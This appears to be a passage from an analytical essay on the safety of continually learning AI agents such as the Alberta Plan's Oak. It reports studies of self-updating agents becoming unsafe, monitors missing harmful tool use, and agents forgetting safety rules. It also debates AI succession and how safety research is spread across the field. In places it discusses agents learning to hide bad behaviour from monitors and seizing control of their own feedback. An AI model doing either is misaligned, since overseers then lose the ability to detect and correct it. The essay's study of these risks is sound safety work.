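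To check that longer prompts weren't responsible, Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o's rate then stayed at 38 per cent, compared with 51 per cent with the memories. They think the agents learned from the memories how to finish tasks but not when to hold back. A household robot could pick up a similar habit if nearly all its experience came from jobs it was right to complete.

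The best evidence that the updates themselves cause harm comes from *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026), which compared personal-assistant agents with otherwise identical agents that couldn't update themselves. The agents first worked on ordinary tasks and learned from feedback. The researchers then turned off updating and gave both versions new tasks that they could complete safely. The updated agents behaved unsafely in 316 of 720 tests, and the agents that couldn't update behaved unsafely in none.

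The gap is exaggerated, because the researchers searched for tests that the twin would pass and the updated agent would fail. Across all the tests they tried during the search, the difference was much smaller but still clear: the updated agents failed 1,105 times out of 3,435 (32 per cent) and the twins 833 times (24 per cent). The updates also made the agents more useful. In the final tests, the updated agents completed 47 per cent of tasks, compared with 36 per cent for the twins, so developers have a good reason to allow the updates.

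### Monitoring without readable reasoning

Das and colleagues also built a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning and blocks responses that look dangerous. It caught 56 of 79 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90 per cent of harmful responses when the agent had changed its instructions or memory, but only 55 per cent when the agent had changed its tools. One agent had written a tool that hid private details only if asked to. An agent could use such a tool carelessly without its reasoning looking wrong.

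An Oak agent can run an option without stating its reasons, so its options are more like these tools than like written reasoning. The monitor's worst result is therefore probably the most relevant one, and even in that case the monitor had some text to read.

People could instead monitor an Oak agent's behaviour without knowing its reasoning, for example by recording what it breaks and which rooms it enters. Shah and colleagues warn developers against using a monitor's judgements in training, because the system may learn to hide bad behaviour instead of giving it up. Developers of a language model can follow this advice by keeping the monitor out of training and relying on it after release. But the Alberta Plan's agent is always in training, so if an alarm leads its owner to stop it or lower its reward, the agent will learn from that too.

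### Robots that forget a safety rule

The experiments closest to the Alberta Plan use agents that learn from reward, without human text. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026), Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues tested eight algorithms on simulated robots. In one test, a two-legged "cheetah" had to run as fast as it could without breaking a speed limit, while the researchers repeatedly removed a leg and put it back. In another, a robot arm had to turn off a tap, push a button and close a drawer without knocking over a mug of coffee.

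The table shows four of the algorithms. Cost measures violations, so lower is safer. For the cheetah, cost depends on speeding, and for the arm, it depends on how far the mug tips.

| Algorithm | Designed to | Cheetah: reward | Cheetah: cost | Arm: success | Arm: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Earn reward | 2,079 | 7,368 | 89% | 112,210 |
| PPO+EWC | Earn reward and remember old tasks | 2,037 | 6,423 | 88% | 130,253 |
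| CPO | Earn reward and obey the rule | 1,536 | 496 | 85% | 68,818 |
| Safe EWC | Do all three | 1,631 | 393 | 14% | 25,014 |

CPO mostly obeyed the cheetah's speed limit. But with the arm, its violations jumped when the task changed from the tap to the button, even though the rule about the mug stayed the same. They jumped again when the arm later returned to the button. CPO seems to have forgotten how to obey the rule while learning something else. Testers who examined it just before the task changed would have seen a much safer agent.

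Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) reduces forgetting by penalising changes to the weights that mattered most in earlier tasks. This doesn't make an agent safe on its own, because an agent that was never penalised for speeding will remember how to speed. *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods for Control* (2025) found that PPO+EWC forgot less than CPO but broke the safety rule far more. Even if Sutton is right that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable", the cure would preserve unsafe behaviour along with safe behaviour.

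Safe EWC subtracts a penalty of five times the cost from the reward. It avoided the jumps in violations but completed only 14 per cent of the arm's tasks. A mug lying on its side has a cost of 90, so it takes 450 off the reward at every step, and the arm may have learned that attempting little was safest. The Alberta Plan's agent would have the same problem, because it has only one reward and any safety rule would have to be part of it. If the penalty is too small, the agent can get more reward by breaking the rule, and if it is too large, the agent may do very little.

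These results come from only five runs of each algorithm, and the arm's costs varied enormously between runs and tasks, so the exact ranking is uncertain. None of the algorithms used the separate step sizes or continual backprop that Sutton recommends, which might improve the results. However, Coursey and colleagues made the problem easier in one important way by telling the agents whenever the task changed, whereas a household robot wouldn't be told about changes such as a baby starting to crawl.

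### What carries over from language models

The percentages from the language-model studies are weak evidence about an agent trained without human text. They mostly measure how often a model refuses harmful requests, which it learned to do from human writing and safety training. The Alberta Plan's agent would not have learned these refusals, so it could not lose them. How safely it behaved at any point would depend on its reward and what it had learned so far.

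If a language model becomes less safe, its developers can go back to the released version or retrain it on examples of good behaviour, but these remedies would be less useful for an agent that never stops learning. Even for a language model, retraining can have little effect. When Shao and colleagues tried it on one model, the share of safe responses rose only from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below where it had started, though they at least had a safer version to aim for. The earliest version of a household robot would break things because it knew nothing, so its owner would have to choose among later versions without knowing which had already learned something dangerous.

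Other findings don't depend on language and probably carry over. An agent can learn something useful in one setting and apply it in another where it does harm. One misleading reward, like the high rating for the refund, can quickly change its behaviour. The robot arm had no human text, but after its task changed, it still broke a rule it had previously followed.

### Correcting an agent that keeps learning

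Continual learning also has a safety advantage, because people can correct the agent at any time. A model with fixed weights keeps its faults until its developers release a new version. Suppose a robot breaks a rule about 30 times a week. If a corrected version takes 12 weeks to arrive, the robot will break the rule about 360 times. A robot that learned from its owner's complaints and halved its violations every week would break it about 60 times in the same period.

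The advantage disappears if the robot learns something bad and nobody notices. If its violation rate rose to 3 per cent for a week, it would break the rule about 300 times in that week. Continual learning is therefore safer only if people notice problems quickly and the agent responds well to correction.

Some evidence suggests that agents do respond to correction. Zhao and colleagues largely prevented the loss of safety by adding examples of refusing harmful tasks to the agents' memories, although the agents also began to refuse harmless tasks. Shao and colleagues raised their coding agent's refusal rate from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent by telling it to treat its memories as references rather than rules. Safe EWC's violations generally fell during training. But each of these corrections was either incomplete or made the agent less useful. The agents also had no way to interfere with the corrections,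 whereas Cohen and colleagues expect a sufficiently capable agent to take control of its own feedback.

A correction also has to last, and some features of the Alberta Plan make this harder. Suppose an owner teaches the robot to back away if a toddler falls over nearby, but a toddler visits only once a year. The robot's planning would hardly ever use this option, so Oak's curating process might delete it to make room for another. The reward would do little to prevent this, because even if hurting the toddler carried a penalty of 100, one accident a year would lower the average reward by only about 0.0002 per step.

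Designers could protect such options from deletion, but they would first have to recognise them among thousands of others the agent had made. Coursey and colleagues recommend developing methods that explicitly retain safety rules when the task changes. The Alberta Plan's team could begin this research now, on problems as small as the queuing task.

In the meantime, developers could let a copy of the robot learn, freeze it once a week, and install the frozen version only if it passed its tests. The 0.3 per cent bound would then apply to the robot in the flat until the next update, as long as conditions there stayed the same. The owner would have to wait up to a week for the robot to learn from a mistake, and its designers would have to give up temporal uniformity.

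## What is lost when a programme's leaders favour succession

Safety and control research depends on people who want to do it, and Sutton, the programme's best-known figure, thinks people should welcome succession by AI. Critics allege that the safety problems of reward-driven agents go unstudied, that the leading experts work on other things, that students learn to regard safety as unimportant, and that opponents of safety rules gain a famous ally. Any of these could be true even if Sutton's beliefs were not the cause.

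### How much research exists

In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes estimated that more than 90 per cent of AGI safety and alignment researchers focus on language models, which makes his own work "a bit of a lonely pursuit". He made the estimate in passing and didn't explain how he reached it.

Counts of published papers show the same pattern. *Whose Safety?* (2026) sorted AI safety papers by subject and found that agent foundations, the most theoretical group, fell from 17.6 per cent of papers in 2020 to 0.6 per cent in 2025. Over those years, work on robustness, defences, capability control and threat modelling rose from 18 to 60 per cent, as researchers turned to language models.

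Agent foundations' share of safety papers fell, but the number of papers on the subject may not have, even though hardly any newcomers to the field chose it. *Whose Safety?* warns that the shares are unstable in years with fewer than 50 papers, and its percentages for 2020 are consistent with a total of 34, six of them on agent foundations. If about 1,000 safety papers were published in 2025, the subject's 0.6 per cent share that year is also six papers.

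By contrast, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the safety literature, finds that a significant portion of the papers concern safe reinforcement learning. It bases this on the prominence of words such as "robust", "control", "agent" and "explore" in their titles and abstracts. Word counts are a loose guide, since "robust" and "control" each have several meanings. But many researchers study how an RL agent can obey a safety rule while it learns, as in the experiments with the cheetah and the coffee mug.

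Those experiments took the rule as given. Byrnes wants to know what reward would make an agent care about people, and he is probably right that very few researchers work on that. But the broader claim that nobody studies the safety of RL agents is wrong.

He also exaggerates when he says in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* that after language models came along, everyone "kinda forgot that RL agents existed". *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counted papers at five conferences and found that RL grew steadily from about 138 papers in 2017. Language models overtook it during 2024 and reached about 1,296 papers in 2025. But some of the recent growth in RL probably comes from its use in training language models, so the totals don't show how many researchers work on agents like the Alberta Plan's.

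Blaming Sutton for this distribution would be odd. Safety researchers moved to language models because the public was using them, and, as Byrnes notes, other AI researchers made the same move. Sutton has argued for years that language models are only a small part of intelligence. If safety researchers had taken his technical views more seriously, more of them would now be studying his kind of agent.

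### The experts' own efforts

Byrnes's harshest criticism is that Silver and Sutton are "not actually trying" to solve the alignment problem. He argues that the flaws in their reward proposal were well known by 2011 and that people as capable as them could easily have spotted them. He is more frustrated with Silver than with Sutton because Silver talks about safety but, after 15 years at DeepMind, still proposes something that Byrnes thinks any alignment researcher could have faulted immediately. He begs Silver to think as hard about safety as Silver did about AlphaGo, or as he would if he were inventing a very cheap way to enrich uranium.

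The evidence for this charge is a few paragraphs in one paper and some remarks on a podcast. It shows that Silver and Sutton had not worked out a detailed proposal, but it doesn't show why, or what either has tried in private. Silver said on the podcast he didn't claim to have the answers and that getting this right would take an enormous amount of research.

If the leading experts aren't working on safety, the loss could be large. Small details of a learning algorithm can matter a great deal for safety, as the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa does for interruption. Someone who has designed such algorithms for decades would probably find more cases like this than a newcomer.

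The same expertise is less useful for choosing a reward. Byrnes looks for clues in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which RL researchers know little about. Sutton and Silver also aren't the only people who understand these algorithms, and some of the others have worked on safety. While Silver was at DeepMind, colleagues there studied MONA, a technique meant to stop agents from carrying out long-term plans that people don't understand. Byrnes considers MONA too limiting for AGI, but he points out that Silver and Sutton's paper describes such plans as a benefit.

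### What students and newcomers learn

Jasmine Sun, a journalist who interviews AI researchers off the record, said in a June 2026 podcast interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi that because skilled researchers are scarce, the culture around AI matters mainly for its influence on what young people decide to work on. When people in Silicon Valley dismiss caution as the attitude of a "doomer", some who would have gone into safety build products instead. Technical safety research seems less affected, partly because prominent pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton have raised the alarm.

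Sun was describing San Francisco, where the people who mock doomers mostly want faster progress and may have no opinion about succession. The evidence about Sutton's own students is anecdotal and mixed. Silver, the most famous of them, has publicly endorsed the view that AI could cause human extinction. Javed, who co-founded Oak Lab, didn't mention safety in the long interview with Sequoia Capital. Adam White, an Alberta colleague, works on both safe control and the plan's ideas.

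Students also choose their supervisors. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that he isn't particularly good at picking students and that "David Silver picked me." A student worried about AI risk would probably pick someone else, so Sutton's group could show little interest in safety even if he never spoke against it.

Oak Lab may have a similar problem. Javed said the company will grow slowly because everyone it hires has to come to see what the founders see. He meant their technical ideas, and a small company with an unusual approach has good reasons to hire this way. But people who join because they share the founders' vision are less likely to ask why it doesn't include safety.

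### Prestige and safety rules

Sutton received the Turing Award, the highest award in computer science, in March 2025, which gives his opinions more weight than most. Sun told Qureshi that it is very hard to make progress on policy when people can't agree that humans should stay in control of their governments. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, said in a *Wall Street Journal* essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* that few people hold successionist views, but that those who do occupy "stations of great influence".

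Neither of them gives an example of a safety rule that failed for this reason. Sutton's warnings about centralised control would appeal to many opponents of regulation who have never thought about succession, so it is hard to tell what his views on succession add. Those views might even weaken his case, because a politician who learned that an opponent of safety rules had said it could be "OK" for humans to die out would have a reason to distrust the rest of his advice.

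Politicians also hear from scientists on the other side, including Bengio and Hinton, who have won the Turing Award too and have warned about extinction. According to Sun, policymakers in Washington were dismissing AI when she visited in February but urgently looking for ideas when she returned in March, because their constituents were worried. She says "doomer" has been an effective insult there, but it evidently hasn't kept the subject off the agenda.

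### How common successionist views are

No published survey appears to have asked AI researchers directly whether they favour succession. In the best-known survey of the field, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers in October 2023 about the pace, nature and effects of AI progress. Pillay (2024) summarised the results as showing that views vary widely but that the researchers all agree safety research should be prioritised. "All" is probably a simplification with so many respondents, but the summary suggests that indifference to safety is a minority view.

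Estimates of successionism itself come from personal impressions. Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, has offered two figures, which AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) reports without explaining how he arrived at them:

- About 5 per cent of AI professionals think that humans should accept extinction because AI will be fitter to survive.
- About 10 per cent are comfortable with extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior.

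If the two groups don't overlap, together they make up about 150 people in every 1,000, a small minority but large enough that most big AI companies would employ some.

Other observers give no figures. David A. Price, who wrote the *Wall Street Journal* essay according to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, called successionism a niche position with influential believers. Lanier told Price that there were few believers, but that AI researchers regularly talked this way at dinners and parties. In another interview, quoted by Tech Policy Press, Lanier said he meets many people in AI who think it would be good to wipe out humanity. These remarks are compatible if a few people talk about the subject a lot, or if some people voice the view socially without fully believing it.

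Sun has also heard such views from prominent people. One told her at a workshop that he worried less about what would happen to humans than about the chance that "the monkeys" might still be in charge. Another said he was much more interested in what AIs will do with each other in a thousand years than in what happens to humans next year. She doesn't think most people in AI companies hold this view.

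These impressions could overstate or understate how common successionism is, because journalists remember shocking remarks and people may hide their views to protect their jobs. AI Frontiers gives the example of an xAI employee who announced that he had left the company because of posts about his philosophy of AI.

### Why the idea might spread

Jan Kulveit's 2025 essay *The Memetics of AI Successionism* tries to explain why people might adopt successionism whether or not it is true. Most people who build AI have heard the argument that it could be dangerous, but they want to think of themselves as good. They may also feel sad that machines will make human achievements obsolete, dread a catastrophe, want to be on the winning side, and believe from experience that technology usually makes life better. These feelings and beliefs conflict with one another.

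A belief that resolves the conflict will spread easily. Ideally, it would let AI researchers believe that they are heroes, that history is on their side, and that the future will be good. Successionism does all three, as do more popular beliefs, such as that careful people should build AGI before careless ones do. Kulveit thinks successionists assemble their view from older ideas, including guilt about how humans treat animals and the comparison of AIs to children. He quotes Sutton and the roboticist Hans Moravec making that comparison.

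Kulveit offers no data, and his explanation would fit almost any comforting belief, including a safety researcher's belief that they are a hero saving the world. He deliberately leaves aside whether successionist claims are true, so his account of their appeal can't show that the claims are false.

If Kulveit's essay is right, researchers may first commit themselves to building powerful AI and only later come to favour succession, because that belief makes them feel better about their work. Critics usually assume instead that researchers neglect safety because they favour succession. Sutton worked on reinforcement learning for decades before the 2015 talk in which he asked whether it would be so bad if AI replaced humans. This fits Kulveit's account, although Sutton may have favoured succession long before the talk.

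A survey of AI researchers, covered by Tech Brew (2025), found that those who believed AGI was inevitable were more likely to favour fast development and to expect more benefits than risks. The survey doesn't show whether believing in inevitability makes people less cautious or whether people who want fast development find it convenient to call AGI inevitable.

### Whether the belief explains the omission

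Favouring succession may not be the main reason for leaving safety out. Byrnes's criticisms of other research programmes suggest that researchers who don't favour succession don't handle safety noticeably better.

In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, published *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a plan for an agent that tries to minimise an "intrinsic cost", which plays much the same role as reward. The plan does not argue for succession, yet Byrnes complained in 2023 that LeCun's analysis of this cost was cursory and flawed. He had already made much the same complaint about *A Thousand Brains*, a 2021 book in which the neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins proposes a similar component called the "old brain".

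Silver is an even better comparison, because he and Sutton co-authored the reward proposal. In 2023 Silver signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He and Sutton published the same few paragraphs on how to prevent an agent from going wrong, even though Silver considers extinction a serious danger and Sutton thinks it might be acceptable.

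Byrnes ranks all four men above most of their colleagues because they at least saw that the reward needed some discussion. Most researchers in RL and AI-related neuroscience make no proposal about it, and if Critch's figures are roughly right, only a small fraction of them are successionists.

Some people may also be open to succession and still spend their careers on alignment. An AI Frontiers essay argues that many leaders of alignment research at large AI companies lean towards utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most wellbeing. A strict utilitarian might prefer a universe full of AIs if AIs could be far happier than people. The essay is a polemic, and it concedes that possibly none of these leaders endorses human extinction. But if it is even partly right about their philosophy, some of them may be open to succession.

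There are only a handful of cases, and Byrnes judged most of them himself, but they are enough to show that researchers often leave safety out for other reasons.

One reason RL researchers may neglect safety is the custom of basic research. Papers about learning algorithms normally take the reward as given, and a student who reads hundreds of them will do the same. Even people who work on safety seem to follow this custom. A reader of *We need a field of Reward Function Design* commented that language-model alignment has no such field either, although developers use rewards to shape how their models behave. The reader said that most of the work examines the results of a few existing reward schemes rather than trying different ones. If nearly all researchers want more safety research, as Pillay reports, but few RL researchers do any, then custom probably influences what they study more than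 their opinions do.

Small teams also have fewer people to spare for safety research. Javed told Sequoia Capital that Oak Lab would grow to "maybe a handful or two or three" people. In a team of 15, one full-time safety researcher would be about 7 per cent of the staff. A company of 3,000 would need 200 safety researchers to match that share.

Finally, Sutton doesn't expect powerful agents soon. In July 2026 he said that nobody could build Oak yet and that AGI might take another 5, 10 or even 20 years, as 胡含嫣 (2026) reports in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*. In a talk that Byrnes quotes, Sutton asked why people were already worried about AIs that "don't even exist yet". Byrnes replies that Sutton is happy to reason about future AIs' algorithms to predict how they will learn, and could predict their motives in the same way.

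These reasons would probably have kept safety out of the 2022 plan even if Sutton had never thought about succession. His beliefs are more likely to affect whether safety is added later. A researcher who left it out because of custom might add it when critics complained, and one who thought it was too early might add it when agents improved. Sutton has answered critics for years by questioning whether people should want control at all, and better agents would not remove that objection. However, Keen Technologies also appears to have no safety programme, and Carmack's stated reason is that it is too early.

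### If language models get there first

The missing research would matter less if language models transformed the world long before anyone built a powerful agent of this kind. Sutton thinks language models are too limited to do that. He told Sequoia Capital that skill with language is "like 20 percent or a quarter of intelligence", and found it strange that anyone could claim PhD-level expertise for a system that no longer learns.

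Yet language models have made discoveries in mathematics that people had missed. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, a system built on language models, had found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. Models have since solved much harder open problems.

These results do not fit Sutton's remark about PhD-level expertise. They also count against his argument that language models depend on human knowledge and will eventually run out of it, since no human had found these solutions.

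Sutton's main technical claim is harder to refute with mathematics. He told Sequoia Capital that AI can already plan in mathematics and Go because the rules are known in advance. In a proof, the program Lean can work out exactly where each step leads. A household robot isn't given such rules and has to learn for itself what happens when it pulls a tablecloth. Sutton said there were no examples of AI learning a model of what its actions do and then planning with it, but DeepMind's MuZero did this for board games and Atari games in 2019. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to models built from abstractions that the agent had discovered for itself. Sutton also didn't say how anyone would measure whether language is a quarter of intelligence, so no result could prove him wrong about that.

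If language models become dangerous first, it makes sense for most safety researchers to work on them, but not necessarily almost all. Suppose there are 1,000 safety researchers and a one in five chance that the first extremely powerful AI will be an agent like the Alberta Plan's. Dividing researchers in proportion to the odds would put 200 on such agents. By Byrnes's estimate, fewer than 100 would work on anything other than language models, and most of those might not work on these agents. The right number also depends on how much useful work researchers could do before the agents exist, but 1 or 2 per cent of the field would be low for a danger with those odds.

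Language models could also speed up the development of these agents. The early steps of the Alberta Plan consist mostly of mathematics and small computer experiments, which the best models now do well. If a model found a good way to set a separate step size for every weight, Sutton's estimate of 5 to 20 years could be too long. The same models could work on the safety problems the plan leaves out, but only if someone asked them to and could tell whether the answers were right.

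### Continual learning outside Oak Lab

Other companies may also want AI that keeps learning, and they would face some of the same safety problems whatever their leaders thought of succession. Cursor already uses customer data to update the weights of some of its coding models. The reader who commented on reward design in language models expects "self-directed continuous learning" to be important for making these models better agents.

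Javed thinks the largest laboratories will be slow to adopt his approach. A new kind of learning would perform worse than existing models at first, and he told Sequoia Capital that these companies are too committed to their products to accept that. He may be right that a small company will go first, but once it had shown that the method worked, a large one could copy it and run it with far more computing power for many more users.

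Cursor's method is easier to make safe than the Alberta Plan's. Because the company updates its shared model in batches, its engineers can test each new version before anyone uses it. Testing would be much harder if every user had a separate copy that kept learning, as Javed would prefer. In the earlier example, one learning robot needed about 2,300 trials a week, so testing a million separate copies to the same standard would take 2.3 billion. No company could do that with physical robots. It might be possible with software, but the company would still have to decide what to do about the copies that failed.

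A foundation model trained from scratch with Oak Lab's algorithms, as Javed suggests, might be safer than the Alberta Plan's agent in one respect. If it learned from human writing first, it would probably acquire many ordinary human habits, so Byrnes's question about how to make an agent care about people would be less urgent. The developers would still need to know how long those habits would last once the model began learning from reward.
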